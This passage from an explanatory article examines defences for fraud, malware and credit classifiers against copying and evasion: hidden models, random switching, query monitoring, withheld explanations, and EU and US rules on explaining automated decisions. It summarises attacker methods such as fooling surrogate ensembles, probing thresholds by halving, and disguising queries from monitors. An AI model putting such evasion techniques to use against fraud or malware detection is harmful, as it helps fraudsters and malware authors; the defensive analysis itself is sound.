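where each mᵢ is 0 or 1 and the operator draws a new set of them every time. For any one query this looks like withholding. Over many queries, however, every feature affects some of the answers, so an attacker can learn about all of them.

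*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019) tested feature nullification on a neural network that detected Android malware from the permissions apps requested. The attackers had full access to the network. Nullification reduced one attack's success rate from 100% to 13.7%, but another attack, which adds the most influential permissions one at a time, still succeeded every time.

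The defended network also missed 85.6% of unaltered malware, compared with 11.7% for the ordinary network. Malware evaded the defended network less often after the first attack had altered it than before, so that attack's low success rate is hard to attribute to the defence. The researchers add that their results varied a lot, and their test set contained only about 50 malicious apps.

### Moving targets

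Random switching is a type of moving-target defence, a group of methods that change how they produce answers over time. Some may answer the same query differently at different times. Others replace their models only when triggered, such as when a user reaches a query limit.

Rashid and Such were the first to evaluate several such defences for malware detection. Their attacker did not know that the target model was changing, but prepared for the possibility by training a varied group of surrogate models. The attacker altered a malicious file until it fooled a set share of the surrogates, such as three-quarters, and only then submitted it. A file that fools many different models will probably fool whichever one the defender is using.

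This method evaded detection at high rates with both Android and Windows malware, achieving up to 50% more evasion than earlier attacks. It needed answers for at most 100 files to train the surrogates. Rashid and Such also showed that an attacker could learn how the defences produced their predictions and, in some cases, recover important settings. They altered descriptions of the malware's features and applied rules to keep the changes plausible, which is a weaker check than running the altered programs.

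The same method could threaten a hidden detection model. An attacker with their own labelled examples could train some surrogates on the features that the operator withholds, and submit only inputs that fool those surrogates as well.

### Releasing less with each answer

Returning labels instead of probabilities is a simple way to release less information. It makes a simple classifier about twenty times as hard to copy, and the operator loses little if users don't need the probabilities.

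Delaying the consequences also withholds information, though only for a while. Suppose the marketplace at first appears to accept every order, then cancels the bad ones together each night. A fraudster who wants to find a cut-off between $200 and $800 to the nearest dollar can do so by repeated halving with ten orders, but this now takes ten days. To save time, the fraudster can place several orders a day, spread evenly over the remaining range. With m orders a day, each night's answers shrink the range by a factor of m + 1, so r days are enough if

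(m + 1)^r ≥ 600

| Days | Orders per day | Total orders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 599 | 599 |

Delayed enforcement makes a fraudster choose between waiting and placing more orders, which is easier to notice. It hardly affects an attacker who copies the model by solving equations, because that attacker can choose all the queries in advance and wait once. It also makes honest customers wait, and it is unsuitable for a malware scanner that has to decide before a program runs. No known experiment measures how much delayed enforcement hinders copying or evasion.

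### Withholding explanations

Some services explain each answer. Two common methods are SHAP, which scores each feature by how much it influenced the answer, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near the input. By default, LIME divides each numerical feature into four ranges, so its explanations also show the edges of the range that contains the input's value. The AUTOLYCUS attack changes the highest-ranked features and, when it has LIME's edges, moves each one's value just past an edge.

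In *CUTPURSE*, Magara and colleagues tested the rankings and the edges separately on six data sets and five families of classifier: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. For the main comparisons, they retrained each classifier on ten splits of the data. SHAP's rankings were no better overall than random choice. Neither were LIME's, which changed fidelity by an average of −0.64 percentage points (95% interval −2.53 to +1.18).

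LIME's edges raised AUTOLYCUS's fidelity by 6.7 percentage points on average. For a logistic regression that distinguished 17 kinds of crop, they raised it by 41 points, from 39.5% to 80.4%, so withholding them looks like a strong defence.

But the default edges do not depend on the classifier. They are quartiles, the values that divide the explainer's background data into four equal parts, and an attacker with similar data can calculate them. Magara and colleagues checked this in the 12 combinations of data and classifier where the edges had clearly helped. The attacker's own edges worked as well as the service's, averaging 0.7 points better. For the crop classifier, edges calculated from a single example of each crop raised fidelity by 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 for the service's edges. For a logistic regression that classifies handwritten digits, one example per digit gave only 12.9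 of a possible 18.6 points.

CUTPURSE is also the name of the attack built from this finding. It uses the attacker's own edges and requests no explanations. It mixes and mutates known inputs to reach parts of the data that small changes would miss, then searches for the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between inputs with different labels. The table gives average fidelity over all 30 combinations.

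| Attack | Explanations used | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Random features, fixed steps | none | 68.8% |
| AUTOLYCUS with edges withheld | rankings | 69.6% |
| AUTOLYCUS | rankings and edges | 76.3% |
| Random features, attacker's own edges | none | 76.8% |
| CUTPURSE | none | 80.1% |

On data with numerical features, CUTPURSE's fidelity was 16.3 points higher than AUTOLYCUS's when AUTOLYCUS lacked the edges, and 7.0 points higher when AUTOLYCUS had them. On the two data sets with only categorical features, where quartiles mean little, CUTPURSE's fidelity was 2.5 points lower. CUTPURSE could also fall behind with only 100 queries, because it used up to 55 of them for preparation.

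These results assume that the attacker has some real inputs from the same field, that the service returns probabilities, and that the surrogate is from the same model family as the classifier. The first assumption matters most for the edges. When the attacker had examples of only six of the 17 crops, or four of the ten digits, the service's edges gave 5.4 points more fidelity than the attacker's. The experiments covered only SHAP and LIME on tabular data, and did not include neural networks. They also did not cover counterfactual explanations, which can reveal far more.

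An operator who withholds features has another reason to keep rankings private. As SHAP scores are usually calculated, a feature that the classifier ignores always scores zero. Anyone who collected a few explanations from the marketplace could soon list the features the classifier does not use. An attacker can assemble the same list from ordinary queries, but the explanations would save them work.

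### Watching who collects the answers

Query monitoring leaves the classifier's answers unchanged and looks for suspicious patterns in the queries. PRADA, for example, assumes that the distances between honest queries follow a normal distribution, and raises an alarm when the distances stop fitting it. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) reports that attackers can evade PRADA by shaping their queries to fit the expected distribution, and describes similar weaknesses in other monitors. An attacker can defeat a monitor that checks each account separately by using many accounts, and can defeat one that looks for similar queries by varying the queries.

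MalProtect, their own monitor for malware detectors, examines recent queries from all users together. It scores them in several ways, including how close they are to one another, how many features they share and how badly an autoencoder reconstructs them. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress and rebuild normal inputs, so it tends to rebuild unusual ones poorly. Another model combines the scores to predict whether an attack is under way.

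In its designers' tests, MalProtect cut the evasion rate of query attacks by more than 80%, and even an attacker who knew exactly how it worked could not achieve significant evasion. That is better evidence than most monitors have, though the designers also devised the attack. The tests also mainly concern evasion, in which an attacker repeatedly alters the same malicious file. A monitor would have much less evidence of an attack if someone copied a logistic regression with 41 ordinary-looking orders.

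Every monitor also has to tolerate some odd behaviour from honest users, such as a customer who may place almost the same order five times in a row when a payment fails. Hooda et al., in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of similarity-based monitors can detect for a given rate of false alarms.

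Cryptography suggests a more basic limit for monitors that judge clients only by their queries. For models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent, no efficient monitor can guarantee both that honest clients can use the service freely and that nobody can copy the model, if a strong form of a standard assumption holds. The assumption, learning parity with noise, is that a certain kind of equation becomes very hard to solve when some of the given answers are wrong. An attacker can use this to disguise useful queries so that no efficient test can tell them from harmless ones, and only the attacker has the secret needed to decode the answers.

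The disguised queries still have to resemble queries that the monitor accepts from honest clients. The marketplace may be easier to protect than the theorem suggests, because its honest customers send a narrow range of orders. It would lose much of that advantage against an attacker who has real orders to imitate.

### Which defences work together

The table compares the defences by what they keep from an attacker and how the attacker can respond.

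| Defence | What it hides | Attacker it hinders most | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding features | how the withheld features relate to the true class | one who invents queries | lower accuracy, and often easier evasion | the attacker has real records or guesses well |
| Switching between models | which model is answering | one who trusts each answer | some extra errors | the attacker repeats queries or fools all the models |
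| Random feature nullification | which features count for a given query | one who plans for a fixed model | many extra errors in the one test described here | the attacker averages over many queries |
| Returning only labels | the classifier's confidence | one who solves equations | users get no probabilities | the attacker sends more queries |
| Delayed enforcement | the answer, for a time | one who needs each answer to choose the next query | slower service | the attacker sends queries in batches |
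| Withholding explanations | rankings, edges or counterfactuals | one with no data of their own | users don't learn the reasons | the attacker calculates substitutes |
| Query monitoring | nothing, but it can cut off access | one whose queries look alike or unusual | false alarms | the attacker spreads or disguises the queries |

Returning only labels combines well with withholding features because it makes it harder for attackers to confirm that a feature has exactly no effect. The 2018 experiments on withheld features used this combination, since their simulated attackers saw only whether an input passed.

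Delay helps in a different way, by leaving time to act on a late warning. In the earlier Predict-Detect example, the warning came only after about 62 orders. If the marketplace shipped nothing until the next day, it could still cancel many of the fraudulent orders, and canceling them in a batch would conceal the reason for each cancellation.

A query monitor can use the withheld features as evidence. If a fraudster spreads 41 probes over 41 accounts, the probes may look unrelated in account age, new cards and order value, but device records could show that they all came from one phone. As with the hidden model's warnings, the marketplace should not immediately block orders from that phone. No known experiment combines withholding with either delay or query monitoring.

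Random switching is compatible with withholding only if every model in the rotation ignores the withheld features, because repeated queries would otherwise expose them.

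## What does withholding features cost, and when is it worth paying?

Withholding features hurts the operator every day but helps only when somebody attacks. The steadiest harm is that a classifier without good features turns away more honest users and misses more ordinary fraud by people who have never probed it. The measured accuracy losses of 0.1 to 4.2 percentage points would mean 1,000 to 42,000 extra errors per million orders.

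Attacks also keep succeeding until the operator notices them, so the marketplace loses goods however good the hidden model is.

The operator also has to retrain the second model, investigate its warnings and keep collecting features that never contribute to an answer. Labelling costs come in bursts, after each warning.

Some operators can't use the defence, because each half of the features has to support an accurate model. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that most cybersecurity data sets can meet this condition, since they combine many separate sources of information. A small lender with five useful measurements might not meet it. If one feature provides nearly all the predictive power, the model without it will be inaccurate.

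### A break-even rule

Withholding pays for itself when

n × d × h > e × c + m

where n is the number of attack campaigns per month, d is how many days sooner the operator stops each one, and h is the loss per day of attack. On the other side, e is the number of extra errors per month, c is the average cost of an error, and m is the monthly cost of the second model, including labels.

Suppose the marketplace makes 5,000 extra errors a month at $2 each, which costs $10,000. It faces one campaign every two months, and the hidden model helps stop each one five days sooner. Each of those days would have cost the marketplace $6,000. This saves 0.5 × 5 × $6,000, or $15,000 a month, which leaves $5,000 to pay for the second model. These figures are invented, and fairly small changes would reverse the result. The table changes one input at a time and treats the second model as free.

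| Input | Assumed value | Withholding loses money if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors per month | 5,000 | above 7,500 |
| Cost per error | $2 | above $3 |
| Time between campaigns | 2 months | longer than 3 months |
| Days saved per campaign | 5 | below about 3.3 |
| Loss per day of attack | $6,000 | below $4,000 |

The cost per error is probably the easiest to underestimate, because an honest customer whose order fails may never come back. At $4 per error, the marketplace would lose $5,000 a month by withholding features, even if the second model were free.

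The rule also assumes that campaigns are equally frequent with and without withholding, although a classifier with fewer features may be easier to evade. Suppose each campaign lasts 12 days without withholding and seven days with it. At one campaign every two months, attacks cost $36,000 a month without withholding and $21,000 with it. If easier evasion led attackers to launch a campaign every seven weeks instead, attacks would cost about $26,000 a month with withholding, and the cost of the extra errors would cancel the remaining saving of about $10,000.

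The days saved depend on what the operator would have done otherwise. If random checks on a few orders would have revealed each campaign three days sooner, only the other two days are due to withholding. Those two days are worth $6,000 a month, which is less than the errors cost.

### Giving manipulable features less weight

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers applied to people who adapt to them. It offers another reason, unrelated to detecting attacks, to rely less on some features.

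Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider an operator who wants to estimate a person's true quality η from a measurement x. The operator gives each person a score y = βx + β₀, where β is the weight on the measurement. People want high scores, so they inflate the measurement:

x = η + mβγ

Here γ is a person's skill at gaming the measurement, and m now stands for how easy the measurement is to manipulate. Putting more weight on the measurement uses more of its information but also encourages people to inflate it more. If everyone inflated it equally, the operator could subtract the inflation. The harm comes from differences in skill, which make it hard to tell whether a high measurement reflects a good applicant or skilled manipulation.

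Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which m = 1 and in which η and γ are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. With the best choice of β₀, the average squared error is then

(1 − β)² + β⁴

| Weight β | How the operator arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fits data from before anyone had a reason to manipulate | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | refits to new data until the weight stops changing | 0.32 |
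| 0.59 | minimises the error, allowing for manipulation | 0.29 |
| 0 | ignores the measurement | 1.00 |

The best weight is lower than the one that repeated refitting produces, and it is hard to maintain. Once people have adapted to a weight of 0.59, refitting to the new data gives 0.74, and an operator who adopts that weight brings the manipulation back. In a competitive market, a bank that kept its weight low would be at a disadvantage.

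This supports reducing a feature's weight rather than withholding the feature. In the example, ignoring the measurement is as bad as using it naively, and the best weight approaches zero only as manipulation becomes unlimited. The example also shows why a hidden model is attractive. When the measurement has zero weight, nobody has a reason to inflate it, so it reveals true quality perfectly. But the operator gains from this only by acting on the measurement, and people who notice that will start to inflate it.

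The model has only one measurement and treats all manipulation as worthless. Frankel and Kartik suggest that an operator with several measurements should reduce the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. A credit score might therefore rely relatively more on the length of someone's credit history and less on how much of their credit limit they use. The conclusion reverses if the operator values the skill behind the manipulation highly enough, as a college might if it wants students who are good at preparing for tests. In the case above, this happens when that skill makes up more than about 38% of what the operator wants to measure.

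### When secrecy hurts the classifier's owner

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when people adapt to a rule they can't see. They started from a 2016 model by Moritz Hardt and others, in which people know the rule and change their features whenever acceptance is worth more to them than the effort or expense of changing them. The operator expects these changes and sets a higher standard.

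Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone with a true score of at least 50, and every applicant finds it worth the effort to raise their score by up to 10 points to pass. If the lender announces a pass mark of 60, everyone at 50 or above will reach it and nobody below 50 will. The lender makes no mistakes, but many qualified applicants have to spend effort to pass.

Now suppose the lender keeps the pass mark secret, and applicants conclude from other people's results that it is 57. Those between 50 and 57 raise their scores to 57 and fail. Those between 57 and 60 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and also fail. If applicants guess 63 instead, only those between 50 and 53 fail, because they think the mark is out of reach. Because people raise their scores exactly as far as they think they need to, a guess three points too low can make the lender lose every qualified applicant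 within ten points of the true standard.

Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

error rate when people have to guess the rule − error rate when they know it

They proved that everyone whose result changes under secrecy goes from acceptance to rejection. Let Q be the share of all applicants who are qualified and make this switch, and U the share who are unqualified and make it. The price of opacity is then Q − U. An open rule would have accepted the unqualified group by mistake, so U can't exceed the open rule's error rate. Secrecy therefore always hurts the lender if Q + U is more than twice that error rate. For example, if an open rule is wrong about 4% of applicants, secrecy hurts the lender once it switches more than 8% of all applicants from acceptance to rejection.

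The researchers tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, by simulating applicants who could alter six features. When applicants knew the rule, the classifier from the 2016 model was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier on unaltered data, which was right 84% of the time. Its accuracy was about nine percentage points lower when each applicant had to learn the rule from a few examples, and about four points lower when each had 4,096. With few examples, it rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted had they known the rule, so people with few acquaintances to learn from would be hurt most.

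The applicants' behaviour was simulated, and "qualified" meant having a good risk grade from Prosper, whether or not the person repaid the loan. The lender in these tests also wrongly assumed that applicants knew the rule. A lender that could predict applicants' guesses about the rule could allow for them. Secrecy doesn't always hurt. In one artificial population, the price of opacity was negative however many examples people had.

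### Applicants and attackers

Some of the applicants who game a lender's classifier are qualified, and the lender wants them to succeed. The marketplace never wants a fraudster to succeed, and its honest customers presumably don't adjust their orders to satisfy a classifier. If only fraudsters adapt, Q is zero and the price of opacity can't be positive. Ghalme and colleagues' results are therefore a serious objection to secrecy in lending but a weak one in fraud detection.

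Loan applicants also have less opportunity to probe than attackers, who may send thousands of queries. An applicant usually applies a few times and learns the rest from friends or websites. But applicants can pool what they know. Ghalme and colleagues mention OpenSCHUFA, a project that asked the German public to donate data to help reverse-engineer the country's secret credit score. Because donated data are real records, they can reveal withheld features as well as used ones.

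Some things applicants do to raise their scores are also useful in themselves. Paying off a debt can both raise an applicant's score and make them more likely to repay the next loan. A lender that withheld debt from its decisions would remove that incentive to pay it off.

An operator can withhold features and still avoid the price of opacity by publishing the deployed rule and keeping only the hidden model secret. Honest applicants would then know exactly what they need. Attackers would know it too and could skip the probing, but they would still have to guess at the withheld features.

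### Explaining automated decisions in the EU

The EU Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) set out how much a company has to explain about an automated assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, and claimed that trade secrecy protected it from explaining further.

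The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. It also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for the person to understand which of their data the company used. A formula or a list of every computing step is not enough, because most people couldn't follow it. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, but that is close to a counterfactual, which can also help an attacker copy a classifier.

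The court ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access in such cases, and the court ruled that the GDPR does not allow it.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package proposed changing the GDPR's article on automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, describes that article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member states dropped the proposed change. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in May on the package's separate AI part, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). As of December 2026, no known amendment has changed the right to an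 explanation.

### Giving reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law requires reasons for a narrower set of decisions but allows less secrecy about which factors counted. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must disclose its principal reasons. The official interpretation from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, requires those reasons to accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB also says that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

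A lender that buys its withheld features from another company may also have to notify applicants it refuses because of them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that this requirement can apply when a refusal is based on third-party information about someone's creditworthiness, character or reputation.

The CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on these duties, but withdrawing guidance does not amend the regulation. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* includes a 2022 circular on credit decisions that use complex algorithms, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists a 2023 circular on the sample forms for giving reasons. NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) points out that, in its withdrawal notice, the CFPB did not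 question the content of any of the documents. The law firm Krieg DeVault writes that a lender can't excuse noncompliance by arguing that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, to the rules on indirect discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes for particular groups. None removes the duty to give reasons.

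### Watching for attacks and acting on them

Neither set of rules mentions withheld features, but both depend on what the operator used to reach a decision. Suppose the marketplace lets customers pay in instalments, so some of its refusals are credit refusals. The explanation it has to give for those depends on whether and how it uses the device count.

| Use of the device count | Affects a decision about this customer? | Belongs in the explanation? |
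|---|---|---|
| Counting disagreements between the models across all orders | no | no |
| Moving it into the deployed classifier after an attack | yes, if it counted against the customer | yes |
| Refusing credit to a customer whom the hidden model flags | yes | yes |

In the first row, the device count is fully withheld, so an honest explanation of a refusal can leave it out. In the last row, the hidden model also makes decisions, so the marketplace would be giving a false reason if it blamed the refusal on account age.

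Human review may not avoid the problem. If the experts who examine orders after a warning only label them for retraining, no customer's result changes. If they also refuse credit after looking at the device count, they have "considered" it under the US rule. In the EU, a company may still have to explain its assessment when someone else makes the final decision, as Dun & Bradstreet did even though the phone company made the refusal.

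EU customers can also ask for the personal data that a company holds about them, whether or not the data affected a decision. A fraudster could use this to learn that the marketplace records the device count. The court treated Dun & Bradstreet's credit profile of a customer as personal data that the customer could ask to see, so its reasoning may also apply to a score that the hidden model calculates about a customer. An authority might limit what the marketplace has to hand over, but the marketplace would have to argue for the limit each time.

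A lender that refuses people because of its hidden model therefore reveals some of the withheld features each time it explains a refusal. If it uses the model only to decide when to investigate and retrain, it can keep the features secret for longer, but it loses money to fraud it has noticed and not yet stopped.
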